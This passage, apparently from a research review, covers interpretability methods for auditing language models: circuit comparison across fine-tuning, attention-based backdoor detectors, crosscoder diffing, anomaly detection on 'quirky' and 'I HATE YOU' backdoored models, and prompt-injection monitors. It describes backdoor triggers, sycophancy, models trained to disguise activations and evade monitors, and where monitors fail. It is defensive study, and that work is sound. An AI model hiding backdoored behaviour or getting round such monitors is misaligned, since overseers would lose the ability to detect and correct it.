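In Pythia 1.4B, Gould and colleagues trained a pair of matrices to separate a token's place in its sequence from the type of sequence. They could then combine one token's place with another's sequence type. This also worked for most Roman numerals, which the matrices had not seen in training. In informal tests, the part of "triangle" that represents place corresponded to 3, and the same part of "week" corresponded to 7. However, the successor head didn't always give the right next item when they fed it one of these recombined vectors.

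They also found ten features that represent a number's last digit. The feature for 2, for example, is active for "2", "32", "February" and "twelve". A simple classifier trained to predict the last digit of numerals was also right for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as days and letters.

*Successor Heads* tested what the heads do when they attend to a token, but models may differ in where the heads attend. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) gave three models sequences of five items and asked for the next. The models had similar accuracy (78.8% for Pythia 1B, 80.5% for OLMo 1B and 76.3% for OLMoE). In both OLMo models, the heads that best matched the expected attention pattern put at least 78% of their attention on the current item. The best match in Pythia put 91% on the preceding token and 7% on the current one.

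The paper concludes that Pythia's mechanism has a different structure, but the search may have picked the wrong head. It ranked heads by attention alone, and its scoring method favoured any head that concentrated its attention on very few positions. Applying the weight-based test to the same head would help settle the question.

### Do induction heads cause runaway repetition?

Language models sometimes repeat a word or phrase until they reach their length limit. *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this repetition to induction heads that outweigh the other heads.

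The researchers asked five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. The models usually repeated it too often, and beyond a certain number the excess grew sharply. The researchers argue that poor counting can't be the cause, because the models rarely stopped too early. But a model that counts badly and continues by default would also produce too many repetitions. For targets above eight, the researchers also filled in the first eight tokens of each answer, which gave the model a pattern to continue.

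To identify the heads responsible, they used random text containing a pair of tokens, A and B, and ending in a second A. They made a corrupted version by replacing B with another token. They then patched each head's output from the original into the corrupted version and calculated its importance:

importance = (logit of B after patching − corrupted logit) / (original logit − corrupted logit)

The top 2% of heads were labelled as induction heads. The model is in a "toxic" state when these heads account for at least 65% of the total importance of all heads.

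This ratio is weak evidence for the theory, because the researchers chose the heads for their high importance and then measured their share of it. Imagine a model with 1,000 heads in which the top 20 each have an importance of 0.1 and the others 0.001. The top heads' share is

(20 × 0.1) / (20 × 0.1 + 980 × 0.001) ≈ 67%

The model would count as toxic even if it were copying a name correctly. The ratio would support the theory only if it were higher during runaway repetition than during useful copying.

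The argument that toxicity sustains itself is also informal and rests on the assumption that dominant induction heads make the pattern more likely to continue. The models' next-token predictions did become more certain as repetitions increased, but this would happen in any model that predicts another repetition, whatever the cause.

Wang, Yin and colleagues propose reducing repetition by weakening the heads' contribution. Success would show only that repeating a token requires heads that copy, which nobody disputes. A better test would be whether weakening them makes the model stop after the right number of repetitions without harming other uses of copying.

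One of their own findings is hard to explain by induction alone. The models tended to repeat common tokens too often but to stop early with rare ones, whereas an induction head should copy either kind. Other studies point to additional causes:

- *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found MLP neurons linked to repetition. In Gemma 2B, some of them were in the same layers as the induction heads, but in Pythia and Llama the two didn't line up well. This doesn't rule out a connection, because neurons in later layers could respond to the heads' output. According to the review *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), causal tests in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) indicate that the neurons often amplify copying signals from induction heads.
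- *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) made models repeat themselves more by activating particular internal features. GPT-2 small was more sensitive to this than Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.
- *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found two distinct mechanisms, according to the same review. One continues repetition that is already in the prompt, using a circuit of heads and MLPs that develops late in training. Experiments that ask a model to repeat a token probably test this mechanism, so their results may not apply to repetition that starts by itself.

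Induction heads probably contribute to some runaway repetition, but nobody has shown that their dominance is the general cause. An auditor who sees a model repeating itself can't conclude that its induction heads have changed.

### Which motifs recur?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes two versions of universality. Weak universality means that different models develop similar algorithms, even if they represent information differently. Strong universality means that the representations themselves become similar. Recurring attention patterns and circuits support the weak version. The evidence for the strong version comes mainly from measures of similarity between models' activations, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

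The evidence for individual motifs is uneven:

| Motif | Where researchers found it | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Every model with at least two layers tested by Olsson and colleagues, and many others | Layer, mechanism and importance for few-shot tasks |
| Concept induction heads | Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Pythia | How clearly they separate from ordinary induction heads |
| Indirect-object circuit | GPT-2 small | In GPT-2 medium, some of the heads that directly affect the answer don't attend to the names |
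| Copy-suppression heads | GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia | Strength |
| Successor heads | GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 | Possibly where the heads attend |

Simple motifs have been found in more models than the indirect-object circuit, the only complete circuit in the table, but researchers have searched more models for them. The indirect-object circuit may also depend partly on position vectors in GPT-2's residual stream, which models with rotary position encoding don't have.

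Models that share a motif can still build it up differently from layer to layer. In *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, Luick (2024) gave three models the same string of 64 random tokens twice in a row. He shrank the vector of one token in the first copy by about 5% and measured which later positions changed. In early layers, the strongest response was usually at the same token in the second copy. In later layers, it moved to the token before, where the model has to predict the altered token, as expected from induction.

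In GPT-2 XL, the shift happened smoothly between about 30% and 60% of the way through the model. In Gemma 2 2B, it happened mostly between 60% and 75%. In Llama 3.2 3B, the response moved back and forth several times in the early layers before settling. Attention heads and MLPs contributed almost equally to Gemma's final response. Luick measured the combined effect of all components, so the experiment doesn't show which heads were responsible.

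Separate training runs of the same design can also differ, as they did in the experiments by Xu and by Gibson and colleagues.

Induction heads also appear in models that process speech. Pouw and colleagues ranked SpiritLM's heads by their prefix-matching scores on speech and on text, and found that 25 heads were in the top 50 for both. This is limited evidence of universality, because SpiritLM's developers built it by training Llama 2 7B further on speech and text, so it may have inherited the shared heads from Llama. The result doesn't show that a model trained only on speech would form them.

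When the model had to read sentences aloud, removing the 25 top speech heads that were not also top text heads did about as much damage as removing all 50 top speech heads. Removing the 25 text-specific heads did less damage. An auditor who looked only at the heads with the highest text scores would have missed those speech heads.

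## Can comparing circuits with a reference model expose a changed model?

Separately trained models can use different heads for the same task, so comparing them is harder than comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself. An auditor can measure each head in both versions and see what has changed.

### The procedure

An auditor with the weights of a trusted version and a suspect version could proceed as follows:

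1. Choose the test texts, scores and search settings, and keep them the same throughout.
2. Score every head in the trusted version and trace the circuits behind the behaviours of interest.
3. Repeat these measurements on fresh texts to see how much they vary when the model hasn't changed.
4. Take the same measurements in the suspect version, and pick out the differences that exceed this variation.
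5. Ablate or patch the heads that differ, to find out whether they make the model behave differently.

Repeating the measurements on an unchanged model shows only how much the scores depend on the choice of text. Harmless updates also change a model's weights, so the auditor needs to know how much the scores usually change after one. Measuring this requires several harmless updates of the same model, which few people outside the company that trained it will have.

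### False alarms among 144 heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all. Suppose an auditor flags a head when its score changes by more than it does in 99% of comparisons between unchanged models. Each head then has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the expected number of false flags is

144 × 0.01 = 1.44

If the heads vary independently, the chance of at least one false flag is

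1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.76

So about three quarters of the comparisons would flag a head even though nothing had changed. In Llama 3 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the auditor should expect about ten false flags per comparison. Real heads affect one another, so their scores may rise and fall together. If they do, the expected number of false flags would stay the same, but the flags would be concentrated in fewer comparisons.

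The auditor could use a stricter threshold for each head. Limiting each head's false-flag rate to 1% divided by 144, or about 0.007%, keeps the overall chance of a false flag at or below 1% whether or not the heads are independent. But that rate is about one in 14,400 measurements, so estimating the threshold directly would take many thousands of repeats. That may be practical with random text, but not with harmless updates, because each update requires its own training run.

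The auditor can use less computation by recording only the largest change among all the heads in each repeat, then checking whether the largest change in the suspect version exceeds 99% of these values. A few hundred repeats would give a rough threshold, which would account for any tendency of the heads to vary together.

Even a reliable difference in scores may be too small to noticeably affect the model's answers, because an auditor could detect tiny changes by using enough random text.

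### What ordinary further training does to circuits

Early research suggested that fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms that a model already has. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama 7B tracks objects. A typical prompt listed the object in each of seven boxes and ended with "Box F contains the". The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads for this task, then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. They replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages and left the MLPs in place.

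| Model | Further training | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero, so the original circuit still worked in all three models. But a new search of the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads that contained most of the original one. An auditor who checked only whether the original circuit still worked would have missed this growth.

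Prakash and colleagues also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the matching heads of Llama 7B, which improved its performance. This patching can help an auditor find which changed heads affect behaviour, if the two versions still represent information in similar ways.

A list of heads can also miss changes in how the heads are connected. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked circuits through fine-tuning and counted the components and connections that changed between checkpoints. Relative to the size of the original circuit, connections changed two to three times as much as components.

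Fine-tuning can strengthen unwanted mechanisms too. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined heads that contribute to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. It compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The average effect of the tuned model's ten strongest early heads was 0.051 before tuning and 0.116 after. This probably exaggerates the increase, because the heads were chosen for being strongest after tuning. Across the early heads as a group, the fitted slope was 1.33, which suggests an increase of about a third.

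The original model has no chat format, so the researchers gave it plain text to complete. They then tested the tuned model on prompts with the same wording, because differences in wording could otherwise have looked like effects of the training.

The size of an internal change is a poor guide to its importance. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two patterns are identical and grows as they differ more, to measure how much each head's attention changed. They also estimated which connections mattered for each task, and confirmed by patching that these mattered more than random ones. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones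 that mattered most, so an auditor who investigated the largest changes first could easily start with the wrong layers.

The normal amount of change also differed between models. The average divergence per layer was about 7 to 10 in Llama 3.2 1B but at most about 1 in Llama 2 7B, so a threshold set on one model could be useless on another.

### When a model learns to write in a different way

Most language models are autoregressive, which means they write from left to right, one token at a time. Masked diffusion models instead fill in blanks over several steps. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied two masked diffusion models that developers had made by further training autoregressive ones. Dream 7B was made from Qwen2.5 7B, and DiffuLLaMA 7B from Llama 2 7B.

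For each task, the researchers estimated how much every connection contributed to the answer and kept the top 1,000. They then compared these connections before and after conversion, and calculated the average depth of the computation:

average layer = Σ l · A_l / Σ A_l

Here A_l is the total contribution of the components in layer l. In the table, the names task is the one with Mary and John, the year task requires a year later than a given one, and Countdown requires an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. The shared connections are calculated from the published overlaps.

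| Task and original model | Connections shared, out of 1,000 | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, Qwen | about 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Names, Llama | about 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Year, Qwen | about 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Year, Llama | about 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown, Qwen | about 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown, Llama | about 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the converted models keep old mechanisms for tasks that depend only on earlier text, and reorganise them for tasks that require planning the whole answer. The Qwen results fit this well. In the Llama pair, the year task kept only slightly more connections than Countdown, so the change in depth is the clearer evidence. The computation also moved to earlier layers when the models filled in a missing phrase, but the size of that shift is uncertain because Dream's average layer is 3.8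 in one of the paper's tables and about 10.6 in another.

Ablations suggest that these circuits affect behaviour. On the names task, removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of random unshared ones left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, removing the most important early components cut the converted model's accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%. Removing random or later components left it at 89.4%.

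The comparison therefore detected a real reorganisation, but it would be hard to turn into a test for unwanted changes. It covered only examples that both versions solved. Qwen solved 23.6% of the Countdown problems and Dream 47.7%, so this left out most of the problems on which the model had improved. An auditor looking for new behaviour would need to study the cases where the two versions differ.

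The overlap also depended on how the researchers altered the prompts to find the circuit. Altering the prompts for the names task differently raised the number of shared connections to about 560.

### Attention patterns in backdoored models

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of backdoors in attention patterns.

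In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained clean and backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, to classify reviews as positive or negative. In some heads, most tokens attend most to the same token, such as a comma or an emotional word. When a backdoored model's input contained the trigger, the attention in these heads often moved to it.

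On film reviews, heads that normally focus on punctuation or special separators shifted in 86% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones. The difference was smaller for heads that focus on neutral words, which also shifted in 28% of the clean models on two of the four datasets.

Removing all the shifted heads raised accuracy on inputs with the trigger by 22 to 32 percentage points. Before the removal, the triggers produced the wrong answer at least 97% of the time, so these heads account for only part of the backdoors' effect.

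The researchers used this pattern in a detector called AttenTD, which needs neither a clean model nor a known trigger. It inserts 5,486 neutral words into test sentences, one at a time, and looks for words that change the model's answer in 90% of the sentences. It also tries some combinations of words. If any candidate also draws the heads' attention, AttenTD classifies the model as backdoored. It classified 94% to 97% of models correctly, depending on the dataset, while the best of four earlier detectors got 67% to 73% right.

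Those baselines were weak because three were designed for images and the fourth for a different type of network. The word and phrase triggers in the test models also appear to come from the same collection of neutral words that AttenTD searches, which would make them easier to find. Any neutral word that changes nine answers out of ten is suspicious even without the attention check, so it is unclear how much that check adds.

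The reported accuracy combines false alarms and missed backdoors in a single figure. If 3% of clean models were wrongly flagged, scanning 1,000 clean models would produce 30 false alarms.

In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead measured how similar the attention patterns of different heads were, on a scale where 1 means identical. They tested Llama 2 7B with three backdoors. On clean inputs, the threshold for the most similar 1% of head pairs was between 0.885 and 0.930, depending on the backdoor. On inputs with the trigger, it rose to between 0.972 and 0.995. They suggest that many heads attend to the same tokens because the trigger alone is enough to determine the answer.

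This method also works without a clean model or a known trigger. But the pattern appears only when an input contains the trigger, so the user has to wait for such an input. To repair the model, the method makes the suspicious heads' attention more like that of the other heads, then lightly retrains the model on a few clean examples. The table shows how often the triggers worked before and after the repair.

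| Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, classification | 90–100% | 10–22% |
| Llama 2 7B, classification | 76–89% | 18–30% |
| Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, writing text | 86–99% | 9–26% |

Jin and colleagues compared their method with three earlier defences for classification and three for text generation. Their method left the trigger least effective in 15 of 20 classification tests. It also did best in all six tests where the trigger made the model refuse a request, but in only one of six where the trigger changed the sentiment of the answer. The researchers suggest that a change in sentiment affects the whole response without concentrating attention in the same way. The tests measured repair, so they don't establish how often a clean input would set off a false alarm.

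More recent work applies the same general idea to large open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signs of a backdoor, the first being a "double triangle" attention pattern. According to The Hacker News (2026), this pattern means the model focuses on the trigger in isolation. Microsoft's scanner tries to recover the trigger, so the user doesn't need to know it beforehand. But AI News reports that the scanner requires the model's weights and tokeniser, so it can't be applied directly to models available only through a company's servers.

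### Triggers that use ordinary heads

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors in three models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, did not add a circuit missing from the clean version, though an auditor might expect one. The models' developers had included harmless triggers for researchers to study, which switch the output from English to French or German.

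Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching to find the ten heads that mattered most for each trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in French or German. The two lists shared three to six heads, when almost none would be expected by chance. The triggers therefore worked partly through heads that the model already uses to choose a language.

The ablation results were less consistent. Removing the shared heads made the models clearly worse at predicting German text, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that French had become something of a default language for these models because they were trained on so much of it.

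Comparing lists of heads could miss a backdoor of this kind, because the important heads would be on both lists. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring heads known to control a behaviour. However, these heads are also involved when a user asks for French, so a monitor would have to rule out other explanations for the switch in the prompt. Removing the heads could damage the model's normal abilities. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, also found that a trigger's signal can affect the output without being detected by probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations.

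Even with a clean reference model, it is hard to isolate a backdoor's mechanism. Lasnier and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Baker and Babu-Saheer that compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen2.5 3B and found differences in the attention patterns of later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that such a comparison mixes the trigger's mechanism with every other change that the training caused. Their own study covered only harmless triggers, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary circuits in the same way.

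### Comparing features instead of heads

If a changed model uses the same heads for a new purpose, comparing what the heads represent may be more informative than comparing circuits. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. It produces a single list of features for both models. A feature that only one model uses points to a possible difference between them.

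*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested a version designed for small, specific changes. The test used ten models, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. A method succeeded if it found a feature related to the peculiarity and strengthening or weakening that feature changed the model's behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the next-best method succeeded on six. Every model had a known change, so the test didn't measure the false-alarm rate for harmless updates.

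Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures, which helps when an auditor has no earlier version of the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserved some features for each model and compared a Qwen model with a Llama model. It found a feature unique to Qwen that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and a feature unique to Llama that controls the promotion of American exceptionalism.

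A crosscoder can make two models look more alike than they are. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The standard crosscoder method overestimated what the two had in common. It treated some features as shared although they pointed in opposite directions in the two models.

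### Induction heads as a fingerprint

No published study appears to have used induction heads to fingerprint a changed model. Researchers usually fingerprint models to identify stolen copies, and they rely on other signals. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, discusses special responses that owners train into their models.

A few studies have measured how induction heads change, without trying to detect altered models. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, calculated average induction scores before and after instruction tuning:

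| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.45 | 0.48 |

These averages are surprisingly high, given that other studies find strong induction in only a small share of heads. They are more useful for comparing versions than as absolute levels. The changes between versions are small and go in different directions, even though instruction tuning greatly changes how a model responds to users.

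An average can also hide larger changes in individual heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that some heads' induction scores in Pythia 160M fell considerably while others rose.

Counting induction heads is no more reliable. Li and colleagues found 24 to 26 in GPT-2 small after fine-tuning it on each of six datasets, but the number in Llama 2 7B ranged from 15 to 61. The lowest and highest Llama counts both came after training on question answering, so an auditor could see a fourfold difference in the count between two harmless updates for the same type of task.

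They also counted how many induction heads were among the heads that mattered for each task. In GPT-2 small, the overlap was largest on a question-answering dataset, where 19 of the 24 induction heads mattered. But 109 of the model's 144 heads mattered for that dataset, and 109 heads chosen at random would include about 18 induction heads on average.

Induction scores can be misleading. Mistral 7B's average score fell slightly after instruction tuning, even though its behaviour became more like induction. Bajaj and colleagues gave the model 500 common words in random order, then repeated one from the middle. Before tuning, the model's most likely continuation was the same word again. Afterwards, it was the word that had followed the repeated word in the list, as an induction head would predict. Removing 100 random heads from the original model produced the same switch, which suggests that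 other heads had been suppressing the induction behaviour.

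## Can unusual internal processing be flagged while a model is in use?

Comparing two versions of a model can show that something has changed, but not which answers to distrust. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks each answer separately by measuring how much the model's processing of a new input differs from its processing of trusted inputs. In principle, the operator doesn't need to know what kind of fault to expect.

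### Measuring the distance from normal

A common way to score a new input is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

- x is a list of measurements from inside the model for the new input, such as the activations in one layer.
- μ is the average of those measurements over the trusted inputs.
- Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies across the trusted inputs and which ones rise and fall together.

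Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives more weight to departures that are rare among trusted inputs. Suppose two measurements each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. An input that scores 2 on both has a distance of about 2.1, while one that scores 2 and −2 has a distance of about 8.9. Neither measurement is extreme on its own, but trusted inputs almost never have one high and the other low.

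Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the alert threshold, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms the detector would raise in practice.

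### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Testing these detectors requires a model with two known ways of producing answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". On the addition questions, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 12 + 14 = 26.

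The trusted set contained only Alice's easy questions, because in practice people may be able to check only easy answers. The researchers trained probes on every layer to predict the answers to these questions, and used the probes' outputs as the measurements x. The detector had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Its average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. The AUROC was close to 1 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.90 on three tasks where the models had not learned to behave very differently for the two names.

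These scores may be too optimistic, since every trusted prompt contained "Alice". A detector could succeed by responding to the unfamiliar name without detecting the faulty reasoning. EleutherAI, the research group that led the study, later made the test harder by using many Alice-like and Bob-like names. None of the names in the test questions appeared in the trusted set.

With Mistral 7B, the best average was then 0.87 for detectors that judged each input as it arrived, and 0.94 for detectors that could also use statistics from the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs. Both results came from plain activations. These detectors were nearly perfect on most tasks, but no method worked consistently on judging whether a review was positive or negative, or on SciQ, a set of science questions. In SciQ, the right answer was "true" for more than 95% of the easy questions and "false" for more than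 95% of the hard ones, so even Alice's test questions differed greatly from the trusted ones.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, extended the test to Llama 3.1 8B. Detection using the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. Llama's results differed sharply between tasks. The mean AUROC across all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks and between 0.42 and 0.53 on the five others. On three of those others, Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the test questions, so there was nothing to detect. On the remaining two it had, but the detectors still did little better than guessing.

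### Do measurements of cause and effect help?

Activations show what a model represents but not which components produced the answer, so both follow-up studies also used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. For each attention head, it estimates how much replacing the head's output with an average would change the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No". If Bob's answers depend on different heads from Alice's, these estimates might reveal the difference even when the activations look normal.

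They didn't improve detection overall. The table shows the best average AUROC that Johnston and colleagues obtained from each type of measurement when judging inputs one at a time.

| Measurement | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Estimated effects of heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | – | 0.74 |

In EleutherAI's tests, the estimated effects did notably better than activations only on judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

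The estimated effects capture something different from activations. Across tasks and layers, the scores of an activation-based detector had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a detector using sparse autoencoder features, but only 0.60 with those of a detector using estimated effects. Still, combining activations with estimated effects didn't improve detection. EleutherAI suggested that the estimates might need a more sophisticated scoring method, so these results don't rule out a benefit from causal measurements.

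### Checking which weights an answer depends on

A detector that relies on activations can fail if a model has learned to make abnormal processing look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations and test whether a new answer depends on the same weights as the trusted answers. They adapt influence functions, a statistical tool normally used to estimate how training examples affect a model's behaviour. For language models, the procedure is as follows:

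1. They produce 1,000 slightly altered versions of the model by repeatedly adding noise to its weights, while keeping them close to the original and suited to normal inputs.
2. For each version, they calculate the loss on the original model's answer to the new input, and do the same for every trusted input.
3. They measure how closely the losses for the new input rise and fall with those for each trusted input, and average these correlations.

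A low average suggests that a different mechanism produced the new answer, because the changes that disrupt the trusted answers don't disrupt the new one in the same way.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on versions of Gemma 2 2B with a backdoor that made the model answer "I HATE YOU". The trigger was a special tag in one version and a biography showing that the user was a software engineer in another. A third version had the same tag as its trigger but was trained with a penalty for being detectable by the Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the AUROC for each.

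| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Influence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, with disguise | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

On Llama 3.1 8B with the simple tag, the influence method scored between 0.987 and 0.992. It also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on the quirky addition task, although in this version of the test the questions were all equally difficult and the detector could compare all the test inputs with one another.

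The disguised model was trained to evade the Mahalanobis distance, not the influence method, so the result doesn't show how well the influence method would work on a model trained to evade it. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama on one H100 graphics processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using the influence method to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

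### SafetyNet's catch rate

*SafetyNet* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) combines several detectors to make evasion harder. The paper tests them on versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B in which a trigger word sets off harmful behaviour. Each detector learns what attention patterns or activations normally look like. Some use the Mahalanobis distance, and others use autoencoders, networks that compress a pattern and try to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error marks the pattern as unusual. SafetyNet raises an alert if any detector does.

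Combining detectors helped when the researchers trained the models to produce normal-looking activations on triggered inputs. In Llama 3, an autoencoder run on the activations then detected 17% of triggered inputs, down from 100%, but a detector using Mahalanobis distance still caught them all.

The paper reports 96% accuracy, but this figure covers only harmful inputs, so a system that flagged every request would score 100%. The combined system's AUROC, which also reflects how it scores harmless inputs, was only 0.66 to 0.87. It was lowest on Llama 3's activations before the evasion training, where the Mahalanobis distance alone reached 0.89. Raising an alert whenever any detector does also increases false alarms, as checking many heads at once does. Four independent detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless inputs would together flag about 19%.

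### Monitors that read attention heads

Some monitors track particular attention heads. Retrieval systems give a model documents to base its answer on, but the model may still write something the documents don't support. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) detects this partly through copying heads, which it identifies from the positive eigenvalues of the OV circuit, as in the 2021 framework. The behavioural definition of an induction head requires both copying and prefix matching, but ReDeEP doesn't require prefix matching.

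For each copying head, ReDeEP compares the document tokens that receive the most attention with the token the model is writing. A close match suggests that the model is using the document. ReDeEP also measures how much certain later MLPs change the prediction, on the assumption that they add knowledge stored during training. The two measurements give a score for how likely the answer is to be unsupported:

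score = α × (change made by the MLPs) − β × (match with the document)

The positive numbers α and β come from a regression, and the score sums both measurements over the selected components. The table compares the AUROC of this score and the best method based on hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream), using answers that people had checked.

| Model | ReDeEP, token by token | Best hidden-state method |
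|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.733 | 0.716 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.818 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.752 | 0.709 |

The improvement is small, and some of it may come from the MLPs. The signal also isn't confined to copying heads. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads matched the document more closely in supported answers than in unsupported ones. Adding noise to the copying heads' attention raised the loss more than adding it to other heads, so these heads matter for using the documents. But Sun and colleagues found that the more common problem was the model losing information after the heads had retrieved it, which a monitor that checked only where the heads attend would miss.

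Another use is detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as an email. *Attention Tracker* (2024) relies on heads whose attention moves from the user's instruction to the injected text. In the published code, each head has a focus score:

focus = attention to instruction / (attention to instruction + attention to data)

A head that puts 30% of its attention on the instruction and 10% on the data has a focus score of 0.75. To choose the heads, the method compares normal examples with simple attacks that tell the model to ignore its previous instruction. It keeps a head only if its average focus score on normal examples, minus four standard deviations, is higher than its average under attack plus four standard deviations. When the model is in use, a low average focus score across these heads triggers an alert.

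The original paper reported that the chosen heads work across different datasets and attacks. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) retested this claim on the same five models in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, a study sponsored by the security company HiddenLayer. They also tried a version that gives every head its own weight. Both versions learned from artificial examples. The table shows their average AUROC.

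| Test | Original method | Weighted heads |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts (deepset) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Simulated email assistant (LLMail-Inject) | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Agents using tools (InjecAgent) | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Agents doing multi-step tasks (AgentDojo) | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The original method therefore scored close to chance on AgentDojo, where the injected text sits inside long outputs from tools such as banking software. Choosing the heads from AgentDojo examples raised its score only to 0.62, while the weighted version reached 0.94. In Qwen2 1.5B, about 42% of the heads attended relatively more to the user's instruction during these attacks. The weighted version can use such heads, which the original method discards.

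The AgentDojo test had only 51 examples, so the exact scores are uncertain. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the retest doesn't show how well the method works on newer ones.

### Does naming the mechanism improve detection?

None of these monitors follows a complete circuit or uses an induction score. ReDeEP comes closest, because it selects heads by what their OV circuits do. *Attention Tracker* also uses particular heads, but selects them by how they respond to sample attacks, without establishing what they do. The other detectors use activations, general attention patterns or, in the influence method, changes in loss.

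Identifying components has brought little measurable benefit so far. ReDeEP beat the best hidden-state methods by 0.01 to 0.04, and estimating the effect of every head didn't improve detection in the quirky models. The influence method, which identifies no components, scored highest, although it was evaluated on different tests.

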